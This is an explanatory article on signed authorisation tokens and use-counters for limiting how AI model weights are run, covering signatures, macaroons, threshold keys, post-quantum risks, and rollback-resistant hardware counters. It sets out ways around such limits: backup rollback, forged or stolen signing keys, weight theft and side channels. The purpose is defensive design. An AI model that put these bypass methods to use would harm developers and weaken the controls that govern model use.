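# Authorisation tokens and use-counters for AI model weights: what they can enforce and where they fail

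## Model weights, signatures and the place where a token is checked

An authorisation token for an AI model is a signed digital message that gives its holder a specified right over a specified model or device, such as the right to run the model a thousand times. A use-counter is a stored number that records how many of those uses the holder has made or has left. Proposals to control AI models with tokens and counters come from access control, which governs who may do what on a computer system; confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a program's data from the operator of the machine it runs on; the licensing of AI chips; and research on models that perform badly without a secret key. Companies already meter the models on their own servers, but control is harder when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

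Suppose a hospital buys 1,000 uses of a model that drafts reports on chest scans, with each scan counting as one use. The developer wants scan 1,001 to fail unless the hospital pays again. Some program or circuit has to check the hospital's token and keep the count, and whether the limit holds depends largely on where that checker sits and who controls the machine around it.

### Weights as files

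The hospital's model is stored on disk as a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of connection between the nodes of a neural network; training adjusts them repeatedly. Running the trained model on an input is called inference. The program turns a scan into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and converts the result into words. No step in this arithmetic checks for permission, so anyone who has both the file and the program can run the model as often as their hardware allows, without asking the developer.

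The program that runs a model is usually easier to obtain than the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Microsoft published DialoGPT, a chatbot, but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text because its makers worried about offensive outputs. Some users found substitute code online and had the full chatbot, while the rest could not produce any text.

Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Someone who obtains the weights of such a model needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND put the computing cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (here meaning the fragments of text that a language model processes). An attacker might infer the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training,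 from the structure of the weights. Frontier models run to terabytes, so copying one takes time and defenders have some chance of noticing. The weights are still a file, though, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread over source code, documents and people's heads and which nobody can isolate as a single digital artifact.

Some developers give the file away, as Meta does with Llama 4, and these models are called open-weight. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, describes them in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* as helpers that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

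### Models made from other models

The hospital might adapt the model it bought to its own scanners, or shrink it to fit a cheaper machine. The result is a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it was made from another model's weights by further training, quantisation or merging. Reusing only the architecture or the code does not count. For questions of control, a wider definition that includes distillation is more useful, even though distillation does not transfer any weights.

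Fine-tuning trains a model further on additional data, which changes its existing weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train for a new task without changing the base model's weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a large table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, and training changes only the two thin tables *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many.

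Merging combines the weights of several models into one. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form as a weighted average; more elaborate methods first discard small changes, or resolve conflicts where two models have changed the same weight in opposite directions. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer binary digits (bits). *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on running models on small devices, notes that networks traditionally used 32 bits per number but that inference can work with 8, 3, 2 or even 1. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output.

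Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, so it requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights file. The hospital's 1,000 scans and 1,000 reports would make a small training set for distillation.

These operations are easy to perform in sequence. *Pramana* (2026) fine-tuned language models on a school of classical Indian logic by training LoRA adapters, then published the result in several forms. One download contains only the adapter and needs the base model to run. Another contains a model with the adapter merged in, which runs on its own, and includes 4-bit versions for ordinary processors.

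### Hashes, signatures, encryption and nonces

A token has to identify the model it applies to, and it can do so with a hash. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length number from a file of any size, and the widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A token can therefore identify a terabyte of weights with a 32-byte hash. A quantised copy has a different hash, so the token does not identify it, even if its reports read the same.

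The check also has to establish that the token came from the issuer, the party whose key signs tokens. In the hospital's case this is the developer, but it could also be a custodian or a regulator. In a symmetric scheme, the issuer and the checker share one secret key. The issuer uses the key and the message to compute a tag, called a message authentication code, and the checker repeats the computation and compares the results. (Cryptographers reserve the word "signature" for public-key schemes.) This is fast, but anyone who can check a token can also make one. That does no harm when the developer controls both the issuer and the checker, but if the checker runs in the hospital's basement, the hospital has a key that can forge tokens.

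Public-key signatures separate the ability to create a token from the ability to check one. The issuer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key *sk* and hands out the public key *pk*. It computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*, and anybody can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If the hospital changes "1,000" to "9,000" in the message, Verify returns no. Someone who finds *pk* inside the hospital's machine still cannot use it to forge a token, but they could get around the check by replacing *pk* with their own key or deleting the line of code that calls Verify. The stored key and the checking code therefore need protection that the signature does not provide.

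Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it, whereas anyone can read a file that is only signed. Developers can encrypt weights for delivery and storage, and *TinyMLOps* names two deployed toolkits that support this, Intel's OpenVINO and Apple's Core ML. The weights are usually decrypted as they load into memory, just before use, so the machine then holds plaintext weights, meaning the parameters in directly usable form.

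A nonce is a number used only once. To check whether the hospital's machine is running approved software now, the developer sends it a fresh random number, which the machine must return inside a signed answer. A recording of last month's answer fails because it contains the old number. A nonce can also tie one permission to one request, which helps prevent replay, where someone presents a previously valid token again.

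With these tools, a check for the hospital could run as follows:

1. The hospital's software submits a scan together with a token that names the hospital, the hash of the model and an allowance of 1,000 uses.
2. The checker verifies the issuer's signature on the token.
3. It compares the hash in the token with the hash of the model it is about to run.
4. It reads the use-counter. If the count is below 1,000 it adds one and runs the model; otherwise it returns an error.

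### Four places to put the check

The program or circuit that carries out these steps, and can refuse to act, is the enforcement point. The simplest place for it is the developer's own server. The hospital sends each scan over the network, and the developer runs the model and returns a report. Shevlane calls the general approach structured access. The developer controls how users interact with the model and withholds the information they would need to rebuild or modify it. A server lets people use the model without giving them a file they could copy. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. His early example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used through a programming interface.

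Counting is easy here because every scan must pass through a machine that the developer controls. The count is stored in the developer's database, where the hospital cannot edit it or restore an older version. *TinyMLOps* calls pay-per-query billing "trivial" in this setting and cites Google's image-recognition service, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 requests for tasks such as face detection. The developer can also watch for misuse, change the rules or cut a customer off. In Shevlane's scheme, a quota both limits use and slows down anyone collecting outputs to train an imitation. Developers can also offer fine-tuning through an interface, as OpenAI has done with GPT-5, so a hospital could in principle have a model adapted to its scanners without holding the weights.

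But the scans have to leave the hospital. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that rules in healthcare and finance typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. A network connection can also fail. The hospital may therefore insist on running the model itself, which makes the prepaid limit hard to enforce. An ordinary program on the hospital's computer could count to 1,000 and stop, but the hospital's administrators control both the program and the stored count. *TinyMLOps* considers almost the same arrangement, with prepaid model calls counted on the customer's device, and concludes that doing this securely, offline and on untrusted hardware is "not trivial".

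One response is to put the enforcement point in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the hospital's machine. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep its contents from the machine's operator. The developer delivers encrypted weights and requires attestation before releasing the decryption key. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about the device and the software it is running, with a nonce to show that the evidence is fresh. The developer's code inside the TEE then checks the token, decrypts the weights and keeps the count. The developer therefore controls the check on a machine the hospital owns, but relies on the chip manufacturer because the attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys.

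Chip licensing moves the check lower still, into the circuits or built-in software of the processor that runs the model. Under such a proposal, the processor would need a valid licence to compute at full speed, or at all, and the manufacturer or a regulator might issue that licence instead of the model's developer. The chip would not need to identify which model it is running. It would most naturally count operations or hours, so somebody would have to convert "1,000 scans" into an allowance of computing, and the hospital could use that allowance to run a different model.

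The remaining place to check a token is the model itself. Shevlane describes academic work in which researchers train a network to perform well only when it receives a secret key along with its input, so no separate program inspects a token. A hospital that supplied the wrong key would get poor reports. However, the weights do not change when the model runs, so they cannot record how many scans the hospital has processed. A server, a TEE or a chip outside the model has to count them, perhaps by holding the key and supplying it only 1,000 times.

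### The adversaries

The mildest opponent is a customer who exceeds the licensed use. The hospital has a genuine token and a legitimate copy of the software, but it wants to run scan 1,001 without paying. Its administrators can disconnect the network, set back the clock or restore yesterday's backup, and they can take their time. They could also try to take the model itself. Tsiatsikas and colleagues observe that a person with physical access to a device, or privileged access to its software, can copy the complete model from storage. They also list forged licences among the known attacks on such devices.

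A thief who has copied the model weights will not request a token, so protection depends on whether the copy is encrypted and, if so, where the key is. Few cases are publicly documented. In 2024, RAND counted at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two", referring to models from Meta and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if a leak by people who had been given the file does not count as theft. A token scheme has to handle both leaks and thefts. *TinyMLOps* also describes a thief who starts without a copy, queries the model repeatedly, records the answers and distils a substitute from them.

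An insider works for the developer, the chip manufacturer or the hospital. The 32 experts RAND interviewed tended to agree that insiders are a significant threat. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports the conviction of Linwei Ding, who took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that links them. He took trade secrets rather than weights, but he used the kind of access that also threatens a token system. An insider who can use the issuer's private key can produce genuine tokens, which every enforcement point will accept.

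A state with a laboratory can buy the same server as the hospital, open the chip and try to read the keys from the silicon, or infer them from power consumption and stray radio emissions. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including breaking hardware security, side-channel attacks of this sort, and bribing, extorting or planting staff. RAND grades attackers on five levels. The highest covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion for a single target. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about the strongest, and they disagreed particularly about side-channel attacks. RAND also warns against judging such an attacker by what its first success cost, because a state that has paid to develop a technique can reuse it on the next target for far less.

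## What a token states, and how it can be forged, stolen or misused

The hospital's token is what computer scientists call a capability, which combines a reference to one object with a set of rights over it and cannot be forged by its holder. It can be written as a pair (*o*, *R*), where *o* is the object and *R* is the set of permitted operations. When a checker receives the pair with a request to perform operation *r* on *o*, it allows the request if *r* is in *R*. In its pure form, possession of the capability is enough, so the checker does not need to know who is asking.

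Most computer systems instead use access-control lists, which record who may use each object and what they may do with it. The checker therefore has to establish who is asking and then look them up. If permissions are laid out in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each object, an access-control list is one column, stored with the object, and a user's capabilities are one row, which the user holds.

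A password only helps establish who is asking, so the system still has to look up that person's rights. A decryption key is closer to a capability because it works for anyone who has it, but it cannot contain conditions. It decrypts the whole weights file, and nothing in the decrypted file prevents scan 1,001. A legal licence can contain conditions that no program could test, such as a ban on using the reports to set insurance premiums, but a court enforces it after the breach. The hospital could therefore hold a valid token while breaking its licence.

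### From protected memory to signed messages

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a paper on computers that run several people's programs at once. In their design, the operating system kept a list of capabilities for each running computation. A program could use an entry by giving its position in the list but could not write to the list, so it could not invent a right for itself.

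The usual argument for this design is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A commercial computing service had a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

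The same thing could happen with models. Suppose the hospital has one gateway program for all departments, and the developer's access-control list allows the gateway to use both a transcription model and the metered chest-scan model. A clerk in the billing office sends a request that names the chest-scan model. The developer's server finds the gateway on its list, runs the model and deducts a scan. If the server required a capability, the clerk would have to send a token for the chest-scan model, which the clerk doesn't have. That protection disappears if the gateway stores the radiologists' token and attaches it to every request it forwards.

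Dennis and Van Horn could rely on an operating system to keep the list in protected memory. A token for a model crosses a network and sits on the customer's disk, where the customer can edit it, so cryptography has to protect the token instead.

### The fields of a token

A token for the chest-scan model might contain the following:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The developer's name and the number of its signing key |
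| Model hash | The SHA-256 hash of the weights file |
| Permitted operation | Run the model; no fine-tuning and no export of weights |
| Holder or device | The hash of a public key whose private half is in the hospital's server |
| Allowance | 1,000 scans |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |
| Serial number | A random 128-bit number |
| Signature | Sign(*sk*, *m*), where *m* is all the fields above |

Most fields in this illustrative token have counterparts in tokens that web services already use. Madden's (2024) slides on macaroons, a type of token described below, list standard fields for the scope of the permission, the service that should accept it, the earliest and latest times of use, and the key that the holder must have. The model hash and the allowance are the main additions.

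The checker goes through the fields in order and stops at the first failure:

1. It looks up the issuer's public key in its own list of trusted keys. If it used a key supplied with the token without consulting that list, anybody could sign tokens with a key of their own.
2. It verifies the signature over all the other fields. This stops the hospital from raising its allowance, or from moving a generous allowance onto the hash of a more expensive model.
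3. It compares the expiry date with a clock. This stops a thief from using an old token found in a backup, provided that the thief cannot set the clock back.
4. It hashes the weights that it is about to load and compares the result with the model hash, which stops the hospital from running a different model under this token.
5. It compares the request with the permitted operation, so a right to run the model does not become a right to fine-tune it.
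6. It sends a nonce to the hospital's server, which signs the nonce and the request with its private key. A thief who has copied the token but not that key fails here.
7. It looks up the serial number in its records, checks how much of the allowance remains, deducts one scan and runs the model. Without a serial number, the checker could not distinguish a second purchase from a second copy of the first token.

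The signature protects the token's contents, but not the clock in step 3 or the stored count in step 7. If the hash in step 4 covers only the weights file and not the whole package, the hospital could remove a separate program that the developer supplied to filter unsafe outputs and still pass that step.

### Passing on a narrower token

The hospital may want to give its radiology department a token that works only until Friday, without asking the developer to issue one. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a way to do this with HMAC, a widely used message authentication code. A macaroon is a token made of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a tag. The developer starts with a secret root key *K* and computes a chain in which each tag is the key for the next:

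- *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "chest-scan model, at most 1,000 scans")
- *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "radiology department only")
- *t*₃ = HMAC(*t*₂, "before Friday")

The developer computes *t*₀ and *t*₁, then gives the hospital the identifier, the first caveat and *t*₁. The hospital can compute *t*₂ and *t*₃ itself, because each step needs only the previous tag. The hospital then gives the radiologists the identifier, all three caveats and *t*₃. When a radiologist submits a scan, the developer's server starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the last value with *t*₃. It then checks that every caveat holds.

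A radiologist who wants to remove "before Friday" would need *t*₂, the key that produced *t*₃, and HMAC gives no practical way to recover a key from its output. Changing an earlier caveat fails because every later tag would change. The radiologist can still add a caveat, such as "at most 5,000 scans", but the original limit of 1,000 would still apply. Likewise, Madden notes that the earliest expiry date in a token applies.

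A caveat can also require approval from a third party. The developer might require an abuse-detection service to review the request, and the hospital would have to obtain a second macaroon from that service as proof. Because these proofs take little computation to make, Birgisson and colleagues suggest they could expire within minutes or seconds. The hospital's software ties each proof to the main token before sending it, for example by hashing the two tags together. Otherwise a fraudulent server that received the proof could attach it to a token of its own.

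The Python Package Index, which distributes Python software, uses macaroons, although Madden points out that they have no formal standard. As in any symmetric scheme, whoever can check a macaroon can also forge one, so macaroons suit a model on the developer's server better than one in the hospital's basement.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal security definitions for macaroons and covers versions built from message authentication codes and from certificates. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a working system of signed capability tokens for places without a network. Each issuer's identifier is cryptographically tied to its public key, so a checker can confirm the match offline. If one issuer endorses another's token, the resulting right includes only the permissions common to the whole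 chain. The checker must still decide in advance which issuers to trust.

Narrowing a token does not stop its holder from passing it on. The hospital could derive a 100-scan token and sell it to a clinic, and the developer would see only valid requests. The developer could make this harder by adding a caveat that names the hospital's key, since the hospital cannot remove that caveat.

### Forgery and theft of the issuer's key

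To forge a token without the issuer's private key, an attacker has to break the signature algorithm or hope that the issuer generated a weak key. CircleID's *Two More Crypto Holes* (2017) describes a code library for a particular chip that generated weak keys for RSA, a common signature method. RSA depends on two large secret prime numbers whose product is public, and the library chose the primes so badly that an attacker could recover them from the product. For the usual 2,048-bit keys, this would have taken 17 days on 1,000 rented processor cores and cost a little over $40,000. Locking such a key inside secure hardware would have helped very little, because the attacker needed only the public half.

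Stealing a strong key is often easier than breaking it, and one key may sign a very large number of tokens. Websites have the same problem with certificates, the signed messages that browsers use to check which public key belongs to which site. In CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, Avesta Hojjati of the security firm Netwrix says that one signing key "can affect millions of sites".

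The standard defence against theft of the signing key is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key. An insider, or malicious software on the issuer's network, could still use the module to sign a token for a million scans. The issuer can limit the damage by keeping a separate log of every serial number it issues and having online checkers reject tokens missing from the log, but a checker without a network connection cannot consult it.

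A stronger defence is to require several signatures. In the simplest version, the checker has a list of five public keys and accepts a token only if it was signed with at least three of the matching private keys. The developer, a regulator and an independent custodian could each hold some of the private keys. An attacker would then have to compromise three keys instead of one.

Threshold signatures achieve the same result with a single public key. The issuer picks a random polynomial *f* of degree 2 over a finite number system, with *f*(0) as the private key, and gives the five signers the values *f*(1) to *f*(5). Any three of these values determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while two reveal nothing about it. To sign, three signers each use their own value to compute part of a signature, and a program combines the parts into one signature that an ordinary checker can verify. This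 avoids reassembling the key, which would create a new target for theft. The signers can also generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key is not in one place even at the start.

Multiple signers do not help if they approve whatever their colleagues send them, or if they all use the same flawed software. They also add a new way to fail, because if three keys are lost under a three-of-five rule, nobody can issue tokens, and every customer has to stop using the model when its current allowance runs out.

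### Stolen tokens, false devices and substituted models

Theft of a customer's token harms the developer less than theft of the issuer's key, but it is likely to be more common. Birgisson and colleagues observed in 2014 that cloud services relied almost entirely on pure bearer tokens, including browser cookies and the secret strings that let one program use another's service. Anyone who copies such a token from a log file or an email can use it. Caveats that limit when and from which network address it works make it less useful to a thief. Proof of possession, as in step 6 above, adds protection because the thief also needs the private key. If the hospital keeps that key in a chip that will not export it, a thief cannot get it by copying the disk.

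Proof of possession helps a customer keep the token safe, but it does much less to stop a customer from sharing it. The hospital can leave the key in its chip, accept scans from the clinic across the street and submit them as its own. The developer would still receive properly signed requests from the right machine. Malicious software on the hospital's server could do the same without the hospital's knowledge. In both cases, the allowance limits how many scans can be submitted, but not whose scans they are.

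A token tied to a device also requires the checker to know which device sent the request. An ordinary computer can report any name or serial number, so the usual solution is for the manufacturer to put a private key in each chip and sign a certificate for the matching public key. The checker can then have the chip sign a nonce. An attacker who extracts one chip's key can imitate that chip on any number of machines. False or stolen attestation creates further problems for schemes that release weights only to approved hardware.

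In a model substitution, the token and the device are both genuine but the weights are wrong. The hospital might present a token for a cheap model and load an expensive one, or an attacker might replace the hospital's model with one that misses tumours. The model hash prevents both if the checker hashes the same bytes that the machine then runs. If it hashes a file on disk and the machine reads the file again later, someone can swap the file in between. When the model runs on the developer's server, the hospital cannot see which weights produced its reports and has to trust the developer.

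### Why signature algorithms age

All of these defences assume that nobody can compute a private key from a public one. Every common signature algorithm relies for this on a mathematical problem that researchers have not yet solved efficiently, though they sometimes make progress. Quantum computers would solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most widely used families. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the US standards agency, NIST, plans to deprecate such algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Past transitions of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

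In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, which had passed two rounds of expert review as a candidate for a signature standard that would resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public disclosure, although Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June.

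On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on "module lattices", which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. For a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, its running time is *n* raised to a power of order log *n*, which grows far more slowly than an exponential.

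The result does not break ML-DSA. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength from added components, whereas the new algorithm gains its advantage as *n* grows. The new algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack even the smallest version of ML-DSA, and older attacks need fewer, though CIRG expects the algorithm to improve. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes its statement that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

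A separate warning matters more for tokens in use today. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing unpublished discoveries by AI companies but not naming a broken algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", because the agency's list of algorithms to look for includes the elliptic curve P-256 and the signature scheme Ed25519, which uses another 256-bit curve, but not RSA. Two days after the NSA's warning, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that the browser would stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, quoted by CNA, sees no sign that the browser makers believe in a practical break today.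 Valsorda's inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If correct, it would affect even recent designs such as Kuri's system, which was published only a year earlier and uses Ed25519. An issuer choosing an algorithm for new tokens has little reason to rely on the inference being wrong.

A forged token is useful only while some checker still accepts the old signature algorithm, so an upgrade can stop forgeries even after that algorithm is broken. Encryption is different because a spy can record encrypted weights in transit today and decrypt them once the key exchange is broken, whatever upgrades follow. To retire an old signature algorithm, the issuer has to remove the old public key from every checker, because a checker that accepts either an old or a new signature is only as strong as the old one. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A token could require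 both an ML-DSA signature and one from SLH-DSA, a NIST standard built on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. The smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but the extra size hardly matters for a token that the hospital downloads once a month.

Message authentication codes are less vulnerable to quantum computers than public-key cryptography is. MeriTalk reports that NIST considers its approved symmetric methods adequate against quantum computers if they offer at least 128 bits of security. A developer that checks macaroons on its own server can therefore keep using these codes and concentrate on replacing the public-key cryptography around them.

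The developer can replace a key on its own server with a software update, but replacing one on hardware in the hospital's basement may require the hospital's cooperation, and a hospital that hopes to use forged tokens has a reason to refuse. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports an NSA warning that the keys and signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If the issuer's public key is fixed in silicon, the only remedy may be to replace the chip.

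## Counting uses and preventing replay

The hospital's token passes the signature check on scan 1 and would pass again on scan 1,001, because Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) always gives the same answer for the same three inputs. Adding "valid once" to the message makes no difference, because a copy of the token contains those words too. To refuse the copy, the checker needs stored information that changed when the hospital used the original. Anyone who can reset that information can get around the limit without breaking any cryptography.

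### Spent lists, counters and nonces

Suppose the developer issues 1,000 tokens, each good for one scan and with its own serial number. The checker can keep a list of spent serial numbers. When a token arrives, the checker verifies the signature and searches the list. If the serial number is there, it refuses the token; otherwise it adds the number and runs the model. If the developer instead issued one token good for 1,000 scans, the checker would store one serial number and a running count.

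A list of spent single-use tokens grows with every use. Schlesinger and Katz (2026) put the storage at 32 bytes per spent token in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a draft specification from Google. The list for the hospital's scans would take up 32 kilobytes, but a service with a billion requests a day would add 32 gigabytes daily. Expiry dates keep the list manageable, because the checker can delete the serial numbers of expired tokens, which would fail the date check anyway.

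A monotonic counter needs much less storage. The developer numbers the tokens from 1 to 1,000, and the checker stores only the highest number it has accepted. If that number is 412, it accepts any token numbered 413 or higher and refuses any numbered 412 or lower. This works offline, but the tokens have to arrive in order. If two scanners share a slow network and token 415 arrives before 413 and 414, the checker refuses the two late tokens and the hospital loses two scans it has paid for.

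A nonce is a fresh random number that the checker sends to the issuer each time it asks for permission. The issuer deducts one scan from its own records and signs a permission containing that number. The checker accepts the permission only if the number matches, then deletes the number.

PlayReady, Microsoft's copy-protection system for video and other media, uses a nonce to prevent replay. Microsoft's *License Nonce* explains that the player puts a random identifier in every licence request. For temporary licences, which the player keeps only in memory, the server copies the identifier into the licence, and the player rejects any licence that does not match. Without this check, an attacker could replay one temporary licence to play a film indefinitely.

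| Method | Storage | Connection | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent list | One entry per spent token until it expires | None for a single checker; several checkers must share the list | Losing recent entries makes spent tokens valid again |
| Monotonic counter | One number per customer | None | Resetting the number restores spent uses; late tokens are lost |
| Nonce | One number per open request, plus the issuer's own count | To the issuer, at every use | The model stops when the issuer is unreachable |

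### Restoring yesterday's machine

If the checker and its records are on the hospital's own computer, an administrator can reset them with an ordinary backup:

1. The hospital installs its token, and the counter file shows 1,000 uses left. The administrator saves an image of the whole machine.
2. The radiologists run 1,000 scans. The file now shows 0, and the software refuses the next scan.
3. The administrator restores the image, and the file shows 1,000 again.
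4. The radiologists run another 1,000 scans.

The software cannot tell step 3 from step 1, because everything it can read on the machine is the same. *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*, by Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, makes this argument about a one-time certificate that its holder shows to two people who cannot contact each other. If the holder can restore the machine's entire state, software alone cannot prevent the second use.

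Encrypting the counter file does not help, because the administrator can copy the file without reading it. Signing it stops the administrator from writing "9,000", but the old file that shows 1,000 still has a valid signature. In *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects*, Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) pointed out that a signature on a prepaid balance stored on a customer's device proves that the balance is authentic, but not that it is the latest one.

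A TEE does not solve the problem on its own either. Intel's SGX, a widely studied TEE, runs programs in isolated areas called enclaves. An enclave can "seal" data by encrypting it with a key that only the same program on the same processor can obtain. But the operating system stores the sealed file and can later give the enclave an older version. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an account holding 300. The attacker pays out 100 and then 200, restarts the enclave with the file that records the original balance, and has 300 to spend again.

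Nonces have a similar weakness if the administrator can save the checker's memory while the checker is waiting for an answer. Restoring that memory brings back the old nonce, so the recorded answer to that nonce matches again.

### Counters that a backup cannot restore

The usual remedy is a hardware counter that the administrator cannot rewind. Each time the hospital uses a scan, the counter goes up by one and the software writes the new value into the signed file beside the remaining allowance. After a restart, the two values must match. If the administrator restores the original image, the file contains 0 while the counter stands at 1,000, so the software refuses to run.

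Many computers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with monotonic counters. The 2006 paper by Sarmenta and colleagues examined TPM version 1.2, which required only four counters and allowed just one of them to increase between reboots. The specification let manufacturers impose a wait of up to 5 seconds between increments to limit memory wear. The chip they tested took about 1.4 seconds to increment the counter and sign the result, and allowed this only once every 2.1 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 scans would take at least 35 minutes, which is fine for a radiology department but far too slow for a busy chatbot.

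One proposal gets many counters out of one TPM chip by storing them on the ordinary disk in a hash tree. Each counter is a leaf, each node above is a hash of the two nodes below it, and the TPM stores only the top hash, called the root. To increase a counter, the computer sends the TPM the counter and the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root. The TPM recomputes the root and compares it with its stored copy. If they match, it adds one to the counter, then computes and stores the new root. A counter restored from an old backup fails this check because it produces an old root. With about four billion counters (2³²), each update needs only 32 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes, and the researchers estimated that each operation would take 1.7 seconds.

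The same chip could then enforce the limit through what they called count-limited objects. These are encrypted keys or data tied to a counter and a permitted range, such as 1 to 1,000. The TPM would increase the counter, check the range and only then use the key. This puts the enforcement point inside the chip, so altering the hospital's software would not remove the check. The key has to be one that every scan needs, however, unlike the key to the weights file, which the hospital would need only once. (One-time programs, which other researchers were developing at about the same time, apply a similar limit to whole programs.)

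Count-limited objects needed a new TPM command that version 1.2 did not have. Tate (2012), in *Hashtree Plugin for Virtual Monotonic Counters*, later implemented the hash tree in software. In their paper on offline certificates, Sarmenta and colleagues found a way to use existing chips instead:

1. The issuer records the current value of the holder's TPM counter in a signed certificate.
2. For each use, the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM increases its counter and signs the new value together with the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
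3. The holder sends the verifier every signed record since the certificate's creation.
4. The verifier checks that no counter value is missing and counts the records that refer to this certificate.

The holder cannot hide an earlier use, because leaving it out creates a gap in the log. But the log includes every unrelated use of the counter, so it gets long and reveals the holder's other activity. In the prototype, TPM operations took 3 to 4 seconds per transaction, not counting the time to send the log. The verifier also has to run where the hospital's administrator cannot alter it.

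Matetic and colleagues found that Intel's counter service for SGX was faster but fragile. An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. It would last about three days at four increments a second, or about two years at one a minute. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing the battery that powers the computer's firmware settings deleted all the counters. A checker must therefore stop if its counter is missing, because otherwise the hospital could get a new allowance by deleting the counter.

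Their alternative, ROTE, stores the counter on several machines. When an enclave changes its state, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on other processors and waits for enough of them to confirm. After a restart, it requests the latest value from them and rejects an older file. The group needs *n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones. Tolerating one of each takes four machines, and the enclave needs answers from three. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and only one can be compromised, so the next check will include at least one honest machine that stored the latest value.

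An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, but much longer between distant sites. The remaining attack is to reset the entire group, which a hospital could do if it owned all four machines. A developer worried about the hospital would want enough of the machines elsewhere, and the system would then need a network connection again. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) later provided rollback protection for cloud services. It handled several thousand requests a second, with a delay of 30 milliseconds when it used Microsoft's Azure storage.

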